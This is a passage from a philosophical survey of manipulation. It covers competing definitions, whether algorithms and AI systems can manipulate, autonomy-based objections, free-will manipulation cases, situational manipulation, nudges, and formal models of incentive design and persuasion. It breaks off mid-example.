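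Egon clearly counts as a manipulator under Klenk's definition, because he chooses whatever method works and doesn't care whether it reveals reasons. The principal is a harder case. Suppose he believes that his group's superiority is a good reason for the student to feel awe, and that his manner shows her this reason. If "reasons" means whatever the influencer takes to be reasons, he doesn't count as a manipulator under Klenk's definition, or under Noggle's. If it means genuine reasons, the influencer's state of mind is no longer enough to decide whether he manipulates, and we also have to decide which reasons are genuine. Klenk doesn't say what it takes to reveal reasons, and leaves that question for further research.

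### How much intention is needed

Both accounts assume that the influencer is trying to do something, but people don't always know what they are trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks pay her too little attention. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend to. If she is manipulating them, manipulation doesn't require a conscious intention. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Joan's relatives would probably still call her manipulative after learning that she had never admitted her aim to herself, though one could deny that she is manipulating anyone.

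People also call small children manipulative. A three-year-old who wails for sweets knows what he wants, but he is unlikely to be planning for guilt to override his father's judgement. Noggle's 1996 account implies that children who sulk in the sincere belief that they deserve more attention are not manipulating anyone, because they are not trying to lead anyone astray. That is hard to reconcile with how people ordinarily talk about children, or about adults who manipulate out of habit.

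In 2014 Baron suggested a weaker requirement. The influencer must aim to get the other person to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it, but he need not be aware of this aim. Joan and the three-year-old can both meet this requirement. It also allows us to blame them less than Iago, because a person can act manipulatively without being fully responsible for it.

### An algorithm that raises engagement

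A computer program may not have even unconscious aims like a human's. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content, layouts and notifications on a digital platform's users and keeps whatever increases their engagement. Suppose it settles on a notice telling people who try to leave that their friends will be hurt. People would call the notice a guilt trip if a designer had chosen it for its effect. But no person chose it, and the algorithm need not represent guilt.

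One reply is that manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind, so the algorithm manipulates its users. On its own, this reply may also imply that grey weather is manipulative if it leads gloomy people to go shopping. Klenk avoids that result by replacing intentions with functions. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of locking users in, even if no individual intended this, whereas the weather has no such function. YouTube's recommendation system likewise has the function of influencing viewers effectively, and showing them a reason to watch a video plays no part in what it recommends.

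Someone who thinks that manipulation requires intent can reply that the algorithm manipulates nobody. This reserves the word for agents who can be held responsible. But then two users could see the same notice and feel the same guilt, and only the one whose notice was picked by a human would have been manipulated. A company could also avoid the charge of manipulation by leaving the choice to software.

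Jessica Pepp and colleagues take a middle position, holding that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm similarly speaks of "manipulation-like" influences. On both proposals, such influence resembles human manipulation but also differs from it. Both leave open whether the moral objections to manipulation also apply to the looser kind.

On the remaining reply, the designer is at fault for taking too little care to prevent manipulation, even without intending it. This is useful in practice because it identifies someone who can change the system. It works less well if the designer took every reasonable precaution and the algorithm found the notice anyway, since the designer would not be at fault but users would still get a guilt trip.

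Klenk's appeal to functions covers that case, though it may cover too many others. In 2021 Klenk wrote that most artificially intelligent machines could not even comprehend causality, let alone what it is for something to be a reason. That would make it hard for such machines to influence people without manipulating them. By 2024 he saw avoiding an overly broad verdict on generative AI as a key challenge. His move from intentions to functions suggests a way to avoid one. If designers build a system to set out the evidence for and against a choice, revealing reasons is part of its function, regardless of what the system comprehends.

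Whether users have been manipulated may be a separate question from whether the algorithm manipulates. Klenk argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago were a machine, Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful would be just as manipulated. It would be manipulated even if it were true, because of how he came to hold it. On this account, technology without intentions can leave people manipulated. But the account requires an injustice in every case, so Klenk has to find a small one even when somebody sulks to get a partner's attention.

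### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers conclude from these counterexamples that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will define manipulation. In 1995 Felicia Ackerman argued that "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". The word is connected with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness and playing on non-rational impulses, but none of them is necessary or sufficient for manipulation.

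Cohen argues that neither the process of influence nor its outcome can settle whether the influence is manipulative. Maimonides held that a teacher must sometimes give a slightly inaccurate account of a hard point so that the pupil can grasp an easier one. Cohen doesn't regard this as manipulative, although the process is misleading. A speaker might also present a valid formal proof, expecting his listener not to follow it and to be too embarrassed to say so. Cohen counts this as manipulation, even though the process is impeccable.

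Good outcomes don't rule out manipulation either. In Freud's version of therapy, patients transfer their childhood love for a parent to the therapist, who uses it to uncover what they are hiding. Cohen thinks this is manipulative even if it helps patients act as they believe they have reason to. He concludes that people need some prior grasp of manipulation to know whether the process or the outcome matters in a given case.

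His own proposal is that manipulation is a *cluster concept*, which covers cases to the extent that they resemble the clearest examples. To see an influence as manipulation is to find the metaphor of "mechanification" apt for it, as if the influencer were operating the target like a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that make the metaphor more apt:

- an intention to influence the target in a mechanifying way;
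- getting into the target's head;
- exploiting psychological vulnerabilities;
- a lack of transparency;
- effects that the target doesn't want; and
- a departure from what people would expect in the situation.

The coach who hides the rival's results has several of these features. He knows what this runner would react to, conceals his method from her, and causes her to run a worse race than she otherwise would have. An applicant who wears a suit to an interview has few of them, since interviewers expect suits.

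Cohen calls the metaphor "constitutive" of the concept, which makes its aptness look like a necessary condition after all. He can reply that no rule determines when it is apt. But that also makes the account hard to refute, since one can accommodate an awkward case by giving some feature more or less weight. And the failure of existing definitions doesn't prove that a better one is impossible. Barnhill more modestly suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that makes people suspicious and asking whether it is objectionable.

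If Ackerman and Cohen are right that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, a formal modeller could not prove that a system never manipulates by showing that it lacks one feature, such as hiding something. Nor could she prove that a system does manipulate by finding just one of the features.

A modeller might instead define manipulation by combinations of Cohen's six features. If each feature were simply present or absent, there would be 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and she could list the ones that count as manipulation. But many of the features come in degrees, and their importance depends on the situation. She could score each feature and add up the scores, but she would have to choose the weights and the cut-off herself, and another modeller could reasonably choose differently.

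She could still prove things about individual features. In the runner's diagram, for instance, she could show that the coach hides nothing that would improve the runner's choice of pace. This would not rule out manipulation, because he might still be manipulating the runner by sulking.

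## Whether manipulation takes away the target's agency

People can object to manipulation without defining it. Their usual complaint is that the influencer has taken over a decision that belonged to the target. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, holds that manipulation deprives people of agency and fails to respect their autonomy. Spelled out, the argument behind this complaint is:

1. A choice is autonomous only so far as the target makes it by her own values and reasoning.
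2. Manipulation produces a choice by interfering with her values or her reasoning.
3. So manipulation makes her choice less autonomous.
4. It is wrong, other things being equal, to make someone's choices less autonomous.
5. So manipulation is wrong, other things being equal, for that reason.

This would explain why manipulation can seem wrong even when it benefits the target, and why medical ethicists widely hold that it invalidates a patient's consent. But Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has rather little to do with the value of autonomy.

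### The target still chooses

Buss points out that manipulation doesn't take away the target's ability to choose, and usually depends on it. Someone who wants a guest out of his house could carry her to the door, but to manipulate her into leaving he needs her to decide to go.

Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, reconstruct this objection for deception. On this view, a choice is autonomous if the person making it thinks it justified, given the situation. The victim of a lie can still make such a choice, so deception leaves his autonomy intact and the wrong in it must lie elsewhere. By this reasoning, the runner whose coach hides the rival's results is still autonomous, because she sees good reason to sit in the pack.

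The argument has some force, because false beliefs don't generally make a choice less one's own. Columbus sailed west in the mistaken belief that he might reach India, but the decision was still his. Arguably, it would have been his even if someone else had caused the mistake.

One reply is that "autonomy" has several senses. Darwall, in *Value of Autonomy*, distinguishes rational autonomy, which is acting on what one believes to be the weightiest reasons, from personal autonomy, which is acting on one's most cherished values. The runner passes Buss's test, which is close to the rational kind. But she is less able to achieve the ends she has set herself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this too is a loss of some form of autonomy. Buss herself says, in a passage Gorin quotes, that manipulation can prevent someone from governing herself with an accurate understanding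 of her situation. Part of the dispute is over whether to call that a loss of autonomy.

Martin and Strudler think the question is about more than terminology. They imagine scientists who secretly remove a man's brain, put it in a vat and feed it ordinary experiences. Each morning he "chooses" pancakes and sees the choice as justified, but there are no pancakes and he has no mouth. They deny that this choice is autonomous, and think it would be hardly more so if he had fallen into the vat by accident. They conclude that the deeper a person's factual error about a choice, the less the choice expresses her autonomy, unless the error is her own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. On their view, Columbus's choice remains autonomous because he knew he might be wrong.

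The accidental vat also shows that error alone can't explain the wrong, since nobody has wronged the man who fell in. Martin and Strudler therefore add a point about trust. In Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by pretending to love her, then abandons her. Because she trusted him, she let him settle what she believed about him, which gave him partial control over her decision, and he used that control against her.

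This is a good account of betrayal, but it doesn't cover nagging or guilt trips, which can work on someone who trusts nobody. A defender of the autonomy argument could address those cases with Noggle's claim that manipulative pressure makes people act against their own better judgement. Someone who does so isn't making the choice she sees as justified, so she fails Buss's test. That doesn't quite prove that her choice lacks autonomy, because passing the test is only one way of being autonomous. And if Cohen is right, some people give in to pressure without any weakness of will.

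### Manipulation that people welcome

Buss also denies that an autonomous agent would rationally reject manipulation, which someone might claim in defense of the fourth step of the autonomy argument. She thinks manipulation and deception, which are everywhere in human life, are often benign and even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people rarely cultivate by disclosing everything.

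Martin and Strudler largely agree. In Shakespeare's *Much Ado About Nothing*, Beatrice and Benedick both claim to despise love. Their friends let each of them overhear staged conversations about how desperately the other is in love, and the two end up married. Neither trusted the other enough to speak first, so the deception helped create trust. In a more ordinary case, a friend invents a story to get a man to the airport to meet his wife, who is coming home from military service in Iraq.

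One proposal is that deceiving someone does not violate their autonomy if the deceiver reasonably sees himself as acting for that person's sake, isn't correcting a defect in them, and seeks a good that they will share and that depends on the deception. Johannes, in Kierkegaard's "The Seducer's Diary", fails this test because he never meant Cordelia to have the love he offered.

Defenders of the autonomy argument can also accept Buss's examples but deny that the manipulation is wrongful. They then need a way to identify the influence that an autonomous agent would reject, and people differ about what to reject. Martin and Strudler admit that a husband with strict views about lying might resent the trip to the airport.

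### Keeping someone to her own resolution

Manipulation can even support autonomy. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He might, for instance, falsely tell her that her sister would never speak to her again if she went back.

Tonya's choice tonight is less autonomous than it might have been, because she bases it on a lie. But she is probably more autonomous over the following years, because her life follows a decision she reached by her own values and she is free of a partner who would have controlled her.

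If only overall autonomy matters, Irving did nothing wrong. That is hard to accept, since it would surely have been better to find an honest way to help her. More plausibly, he did something *pro tanto* wrong by reducing her autonomy at the time, but the overall gain in her autonomy outweighed that wrong. This preserves the autonomy argument, though it won't satisfy anyone who thinks it wrong to undermine a person's autonomy even for the sake of her later autonomy.

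Irving has an excuse that many well-meaning manipulators lack, because he is upholding a decision that Tonya had already made. A teacher might also increase a student's autonomy overall by tricking her into a course that opens up new careers and teaches her to think more critically about herself. But the teacher would be relying on his own view of what is good for her.

Gorin thinks that manipulation can leave the target's autonomy intact, even while it is happening. In one of his examples, a cafeteria manager knows that people tend to take the first dishes they come to, so he puts the most profitable ones at the front. Gorin thinks that at least some of the customers are manipulated but that all of them choose autonomously. One could reply that this is too trivial to count as manipulation. Gorin's example of Jacques, who kills himself after his cousin argues him out of his faith, is harder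 to dismiss. Jacques acts on his own settled views, so if his cousin wronged him, it wasn't by stopping him from governing himself.

Cohen goes further in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*. He argues that no wrong-making feature, including disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not *pro tanto* wrong. Jacques's case alone can't establish this, because his cousin's act may be wrong for some other reason. Cohen needs cases in which nothing is wrong, and his best candidates are the small manipulations that put nervous people at ease.

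### Agency turned against itself

Massimo Renzo accepts that the manipulated person still chooses, and he objects to manipulation mainly because it turns her agency against itself. She deliberates and decides, but the influencer has made her respond less well to her reasons and is using her deliberation as part of his plan.

This gives a precise sense to Kant's prohibition on treating people merely as means. If a man wants someone's seat and drags her off it, he uses force on her body. If he makes her feel guilty until she stands up, he uses her conscience, which is part of what makes her a person and not a thing. Renzo's account doesn't forbid appeals to emotion, because an emotion can help someone respond to her reasons. Some readings of Kant do seem to forbid them.

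Renzo needs both parts of the complaint because an honest salesman also uses a customer's deliberation for his own ends when he gives her excellent reasons to buy, but he doesn't make her respond less well to her reasons. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, sees a danger even when people respond to their reasons as well as before. He argues that a person can reason well while someone nudges her, so the designers of nudges can rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. In his view, this exploits one aspect of autonomy to undermine others.

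Irving seems to be a counterexample, because he manipulates Tonya for the sake of her own goal. Renzo replies that a paternalistic manipulator still imposes an end on the target. Irving's end is that Tonya achieve her goal, but he doesn't treat her as a rational agent who is free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

But if Tonya had told Irving beforehand to say whatever it took to keep her away, it would be much harder to accuse him of imposing an end on her, though his lie would reduce her autonomy that evening just as much. Something would still be wrong with the lie on an account based on autonomy at the time of choice. On Renzo's account, her request could remove the complaint, which seems closer to what most people would say.

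### Infringing some other right

Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation involves a distinctive wrong. At the start of her 2023 paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* 51(4), she rejects the "Reasoning View" that manipulation is wrong because it impairs, circumvents or non-rationally influences the target's practical reasoning. On her own "Reductive View", manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes another of the target's rights against interference. These are sometimes called "autonomy rights", but Gibert says they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. For example, a burglar can infringe such a right while the victim is asleep.

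Gibert's argument depends on examples, several of which Parmer (2024) describes in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing safe until he takes foolish risks. A negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. All three make the target's reasoning worse, but Gibert thinks none is even *pro tanto* wrong. The negotiator, for instance, owes the hostage taker no apology. By contrast, it would be wrong to shame someone into a poor business deal by bringing up sensitive facts about him, and his right to privacy can explain why.

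Parmer objects that a missing apology proves little. Nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is wrong unless something justifies it. The hostage taker has forfeited his claim against being locked up, and he may have forfeited his claim against being manipulated too. Boxers may knock each other out, but this doesn't show that knocking people out is generally innocent. The conventions of a game can exempt manipulation in the same way. Parmer also doubts that Gibert's examples are as innocent as he thinks, since people often criticise taunting and hard bargaining on moral grounds.

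Gibert anticipated the appeal to conventions. She argues that if negotiators gave up their right against having their reasoning made worse, they would also have to put up with being shamed. Parmer answers that people can give up one right and keep others. A guest with permission to enter a house still may not break down the door. On this view, the shamed negotiator can complain about the invasion of his privacy, but not about the manipulation. This is consistent but a little hard to believe, because he would probably resent what the other side did with the information as much as the fact that they raised it.

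The Reductive View has its own trouble with the case of Molly, who likes Tom and knows that her friend Sue likes him too. Molly truthfully tells Tom, who isn't tall, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says this infringes a right not to be misled. Parmer calls this answer *ad hoc*, because Gibert has no general theory of which such rights people have, and it would be hard to construct one that prohibited misleading people but permitted manipulation.

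Renzo criticised Gibert's view in a 2025 article, *Manipulation and Practical Agency*. His own account identifies a feature of manipulation itself that makes it wrong, though Gibert says there is none. He can explain Tom's grievance without appealing to a special right, because Molly used Tom's ability to draw conclusions to steer him away from someone he had reason to pursue. But unless Renzo adds an exemption like Parmer's, his account seems to imply that the basketball player also acts wrongly.

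The runner can illustrate the remaining disagreement. If a rival faked a limp during the warm-up, the runner might misjudge the race as badly as she did when her coach hid the results, but most people would think the coach had wronged her more seriously. Gibert can explain this by saying that athletes have a right to honest information from their coaches but not from their competitors, and Renzo by saying that competitors accept some trickery from each other but not from their coaches. On either view, how badly someone has treated her depends on more than the damage to her reasoning.

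### Engineering a whole character

In the cases so far, the influencer changes one choice or a few attitudes. In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means something far more drastic, such as redesigning most or all of a person's mind. These debates concern *determinism*, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. *Compatibilists* hold that people could be free and responsible even if determinism were true.

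Derk Pereboom's four-case argument against compatibilism is about Professor Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons. In all four cases, Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions. For example, he acts on desires he endorses, and he would act differently if he had different reasons.

1. Neuroscientists intervene in Plum's brain just before he deliberates and cause him to reason selfishly, which guarantees that he will decide to kill White.
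2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly and would reach this decision in these circumstances.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously, with the same result, when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Nobody designed Plum. He grew up normally in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature guarantee the same decision.

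Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. If so, Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from 2006, involves only one intervention. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of her deterministic world and all its laws, and she uses this knowledge to assemble a zygote that will grow into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie deliberates rationally, judges that a certain act is best and does it, which brings about the event. If Ernie isn't free, and his origin doesn't differ in any important way from that of other zygotes in that world, then nobody there is free.

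Todd describes two kinds of compatibilist reply. A "soft-line" reply finds some condition for freedom that the engineered agent fails to meet. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* supports a soft-line reply to the first case. If direct control of his brain stops Plum from acting intentionally, he differs from the Plum of the later cases, who clearly acts intentionally. A "hard-line" reply accepts that the engineered agent is free and responsible, and denies that this is absurd. This reply is easier to make about Ernie, who leads an ordinary life and deliberates as well as anyone could.

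### Where the target's values came from

Coherentist theories of autonomy are *structural*, meaning that they consider only how the agent's attitudes fit together now. On the best known of these, Harry Frankfurt's, freedom depends only on the agent's psychological structure at the time of action (Cyr 2018, *Carving a Life from Legacy*). Roughly, people act freely if they act on a desire that they want to act on. In Todd's example, neuroscientists implant in Jones a desire to rob a shop. If they also make him want to have that desire, he robs the shop freely by Frankfurt's standard.

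*Historical* theories add conditions on how the agent acquired her attitudes. Mele supports them with two characters, whom De Marco and Cyr discuss in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young, though not wholeheartedly, and worked to turn himself into someone who enjoys killing people. Sweet Sally is kind until manipulators give her a set of values like Chuck's. Their values may now fit together equally well, but only Chuck brought his about himself. Roughly, Mele denies that a person holds a value autonomously if she acquired it by a process that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mind, she can't get rid of it, and she didn't arrange the process herself.

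In 1991 John Christman proposed a different historical test, which Gorin quotes. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist its development when attending to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection; and
3. her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

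Sally fails this test, since she would have been horrified to see what was happening. The runner who came to love medals is harder to classify, because Christman's conditions don't settle at which point she has to judge the process. She might have resisted if she had been shown at the outset what years of praise would do to her. But if she had looked halfway through, when she already cared a good deal about medals, she might have been happy to let it continue.

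Gorin raises the more general problem that whether someone resists a new desire depends on her other attitudes, so one has to ask whether she would have resisted those, and so on. The second condition rules out brainwashing, but it allows an influencer to limit the options she sees, choose their order, or even encourage her to reflect, as Jacques's cousin did.

This matters most when someone designs an entire upbringing. We can ask what Sally would have thought of the change before the manipulators arrived, but Ernie had no character before Diana made him. She bypassed none of his capacities, because he didn't have any yet, and he later developed his values by reflecting on his experience like anyone else. He can therefore pass both Mele's test and Christman's. A test strict enough to exclude Ernie might exclude everyone, since all children acquire some values before they can assess them.

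Discovering the truth may not help such a person much either. Martin and Strudler compare the brain in the vat with a man who loves dogs until his wife, a neuroscientist who hates them, secretly implants desires that make him give away his schnauzer wholeheartedly. Once the brain in the vat learns the truth, he can see that he never wanted imaginary pancakes. The dog owner still has the implanted desires after learning where they came from, and he has no other values to judge them by. A child from a designed upbringing would be in the same position with nearly all of their desires.

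One could say instead that the designer's intentions make the difference. De Marco and Cyr call such views "manipulator-focused" and note that they typically have trouble with cases where natural forces produce the same result. If a freak of nature had assembled the same zygote, Ernie's life and deliberation would have been the same. It is hard to see how he could be free in that case but not when Diana assembled it.

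Diana might still have wronged him, even if he is as free as anyone else. But she didn't lie to him, pressure him or impair his reasoning, so Renzo's objection to manipulation doesn't obviously apply to her. A complaint against her would have to be about how much of his life she decided.

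## Influence through the target's environment

Diana steered Ernie by arranging the world around him, and people with ordinary powers do the same on a smaller scale. In Joel Rudinow's 1978 example, a man called Smith asks a psychiatric ward to admit him after a fight with his wife. The psychiatrist refuses because the ward is overburdened. Smith tells her he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that she'll have to take him. Half an hour later he is back with the police, who think they have talked him out of suicide and ask her to keep him overnight. She isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules require her to admit him.

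Smith deceived the police about his state of mind, but he didn't deceive the psychiatrist and even told her his plan. He got what he wanted from her by making it impossible for her to refuse, yet most people would say that he manipulated her too. If so, manipulation need not involve interfering with the target's reasoning.

Several writers have distinguished what Smith did to the police from what he did to the psychiatrist. The sociologists Donald Warwick and Herbert Kelman distinguished "psychic" from "environmental" manipulation in 1973. Claudia Mills distinguishes altering the internal, subjective features of someone's choice from altering its external, objective features, and she reserves the word "manipulation" for some cases of the internal kind. On her usage, Smith manipulated only the police. In 1996 Noggle was also reluctant to say that Smith had manipulated the psychiatrist, and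 suggested "maneuvered" or "railroaded" instead. By 2021 Noggle called the two kinds *psychological* and *situational* manipulation, but left open whether they have anything important in common.

### Changing the outcome without changing any minds

Political scientists are particularly interested in situational manipulation. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for structuring the world so that one wins. His case studies include gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one side) and choosing the order in which a group votes.

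One of Riker's cases is the chairman of a flying club who arranges the club's votes on which planes to lease so that his own favourite wins. A simplified version shows how this can work. Suppose three members rank planes A, B and C as follows:

- the first member prefers A to B and B to C;
- the second prefers B to C and C to A;
- the third prefers C to A and A to B.

In a straight vote between two planes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A chairman who wants A can put B against C first and then put the winner, B, against A. A chairman who wants C can start with A against B and then put the winner, A, against C. The chairman can thus decide which plane is chosen even though every member votes honestly and knows exactly what is going on.

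Noggle points out that Smith changed the situation so that the psychiatrist would change her decision, whereas the chairman and the gerrymanderer get what they want without changing anyone's decision. He compares psychological manipulation to a trick and situational manipulation to a trap. A trick gets someone to choose one option while the others stay open, and a trap closes options. But traps work best when nobody notices them, so people who set traps often use tricks as well. This may be partly why people call gerrymandering manipulative, since gerrymanderers usually pretend to be doing routine administration. Andrew Sabl adds that politicians hardly need to hide such manoeuvres, because they can overwhelm the public with procedural detail that few outsiders have reason to master.

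Riker saw nothing wrong with what the chairman did, because the club had no single collective preference to thwart and no agenda would have been neutral between the planes. He also suggested that it would be odd to require a man to act against himself. Noggle finds this reasoning less convincing when Riker extends it to gerrymandering, because some maps represent voters much more fairly than others, even if no map is uniquely correct.

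### The situation and the mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases that seem to be misclassified if we call manipulation situational when it changes the target's surroundings and psychological when it changes the target's mind.

Suppose Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship if she does Y. This emotional blackmail changes her objective situation, because she can no longer do Y and keep him as a friend. Suppose also that Iago drops Desdemona's handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. He changes only Othello's surroundings, but he does so to give Othello a false belief. On Mills's criterion, Irving has altered something external and Iago something internal. Yet Irving's threat seems to interfere with Tonya's mind at least as directly as the handkerchief does with Othello's.

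Nearly every influence involves both. To affect what Othello thinks, Iago has to change something Othello can see or hear. Smith's stunt affected the psychiatrist's decision only because she recognised that the police had made their request and that the rules applied to it. So we can't separate the cases by asking where the influencer intervened.

Barnhill proposes using the quality of the target's response to tell whether an influencer has manipulated the person or her situation. He manipulates the situation if he changes it so that the response he wants becomes the ideal one. He manipulates the person if he gets her to respond in a way that isn't ideal, whether he works on her directly or through her surroundings. The psychiatrist did the right thing given her hospital's rules, so Smith manipulated her situation. Othello's jealousy was unwarranted, so Iago manipulated Othello himself, even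 though he used the handkerchief to do it.

This gets the two clear cases right, but Irving's threat remains a problem. As with his sulk, giving in is sensible if the loss would outweigh the advantage of doing Y, and otherwise it is a mistake. On Barnhill's test, he has manipulated Tonya's situation in the first case and Tonya herself in the second. He might say the same words with the same intention in both cases, so the kind of manipulation would depend on how much she likes him. The test also needs a standard for ideal responses, and philosophers disagree about whose standard that should be. Barnhill doesn't claim that a single account covers both kinds of manipulation.

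The distinction may still matter morally. According to Noggle, psychological manipulation undermines a person's autonomy in forming her will, whereas situational manipulation limits her ability to act on a will she has formed well. The psychiatrist knew what she wanted to do with the bed and had good reasons for it, but Smith kept her from doing it.

### Nudges

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term *nudge* for a subtle influence meant to help people make better choices, by their own standards, without blocking any option or making it much more costly. An employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, knowing that most people stick with whatever they already have. A surgeon might tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, because patients seem less willing to have it when they hear that 10% die.

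Nudges are hard to classify as influence through either the target's situation or the target's mind. The employer changes a form, but the staff have the same options as before and almost the same incentives. The new form works because of how people respond to forms. Till Grüne-Yanoff calls such policies manipulative because governments use them intentionally to affect people's choices, and because they bypass people's reasoning by exploiting known biases.

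Defenders often reply that some arrangement is unavoidable. The surgeon has to give at least one of the figures, and if he gives both, one has to come first. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. The defenders ask why it should be manipulative to choose the influence deliberately if people will be influenced anyway.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. As the doors are closing, he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out onto the platform to make him late. The fact that Jones had to bump into some people doesn't excuse his pushing his rival off the train.

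A defender of nudges could object that Jones had an innocent alternative, which was to keep as still as he could, while the surgeon has none because he will influence the patient whichever figure he gives first. Riker made the same point about the flying club. But someone who can't avoid steering people can still choose his reason for steering them one way or the other. The surgeon might give the survival rate first because this patient tends to exaggerate dangers, or because there is an empty slot on the operating list, or he might toss a coin. Having to give one figure first doesn't justify any of these ways of choosing over the others.

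On this view, much depends on the influencer's intention, which fits how people usually talk about manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk cite Marcia Baron's example of an odd apology, in which someone apologises for manipulating a friend but never realised he was doing it. People wouldn't call an accidental bump manipulative, even though it also calls for an apology.

Good intentions may not be enough, however. Mark White asks how a nudger can know what each person's interests are. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen answer that nudges are so weak that anyone who wants something else will resist them. This is plausible for the cafeteria, where a customer who wants cake can see it, but less so for the pension plan. The employer is relying on people not getting round to opting out, so staying enrolled is poor evidence that someone wants the plan. Noggle also worries that many nudges together might reshape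 people's preferences, much as John Kenneth Galbraith feared that constant advertising would turn people towards private consumption and away from public goods, even if no single advertisement did so.

### Paying the target to change course

Nudges often rely on biases, but economists and computer scientists have also modelled how far an influencer could steer a target without biases. Kamenica (2019) notes that economists generally take behaviour to depend on preferences, technology and information. One can therefore influence people by giving them incentives, making something easier to do, or providing information.

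Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, study incentives. They call their problem *policy teaching*. The target faces a Markov decision process with a reward R(s) for each state s, and always follows the policy that is best for it. The influencer wants it to follow some other policy. He can add an incentive Δ(s) to each state, after which the target plans as though its reward were R(s) + Δ(s). His incentives have to meet three conditions:

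1. Δ(s) is never negative, so he may reward but not punish.
2. The total he expects to pay if the target does as he wishes, with later payments discounted, is no more than a fixed budget.
3. The policy he wants becomes strictly better for the target than any other.

Zhang and Parkes show that linear programming, a standard and efficient method of calculation, will find the cheapest such incentives or establish that none exist.

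They test a related method on a simulated child who goes to the park after school when her parents want her at home. In a simplified version, school, the park and home are all one step apart. Each step she spends in the park is worth 1 to her. Getting home is worth 2 and ends the day. Her discount factor is 0.7. Once she is in the park, staying there forever is worth 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … = 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.33. This is more than the 2 she would get for going home, so she stays.

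Now her parents promise a treat worth Δ when she gets home. She will leave the park if 2 + Δ is more than 3.33. She then won't stop there on the way home either, because a step in the park gains her 1, but delaying something worth more than 3.33 by a step loses her more than 0.3 × 3.33 = 1. A treat worth 1.4 is therefore enough. Discounted back one step to when she is at school, it uses 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98 of the parents' budget. With a budget of 1, they can bring her home. With a budget of 0.9, the largest treat they can promise is worth about 1.29, and no permitted incentive will work.

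Without the ban on punishments, the parents could threaten to take away 0.5 for every step in the park. Staying there would then be worth only 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, so she would go straight home. The parents would never have to carry out the threat, so it would use none of their budget. An influencer with a small budget thus has a strong motive to prefer threats. The ban roughly matches Pettit's view that a penalty interferes with a choice but a reward one is free to refuse does not.

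But whether an incentive counts as a reward depends on the baseline. Zhang and Parkes mention extra television as one incentive. Suppose the parents cut the child's television last week and now offer it back if she comes home. R describes her rewards after the cut, so Δ is positive and the offer meets all three conditions. Nozick's slave owner could also meet them by treating the beatings as part of R.

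The parents may not know how much the child likes the park. Zhang and Parkes have the influencer guess, offer an incentive that would work if the guess were right, and learn from the response. If the parents guess that a step in the park is worth 0.8, they might offer a treat worth 0.7. If the child stays in the park anyway, a step there must be worth at least 0.3 × 2.7 = 0.81 to her. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), a companion paper, has the influencer look for whichever policy benefits him most among those that his limited incentives can bring about. In its simulations, the best way of choosing guesses needed fewer than seven rounds on average.

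Zhang and Parkes oppose asking the target about its preferences, partly because they consider questions intrusive. Many philosophers would consider it more intrusive to infer those preferences from the target's responses to incentives. If parents try out a series of treats on a child, she may not know that she is revealing anything, whereas asking her what she likes about the park gives her a chance to argue with them. The method also assumes that the child doesn't look ahead to later offers. If she did, she might stay in the park to get a bigger treat.

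### Choosing what a judge will learn

An influencer who can't offer rewards may still control what the target finds out. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of error equally bad. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

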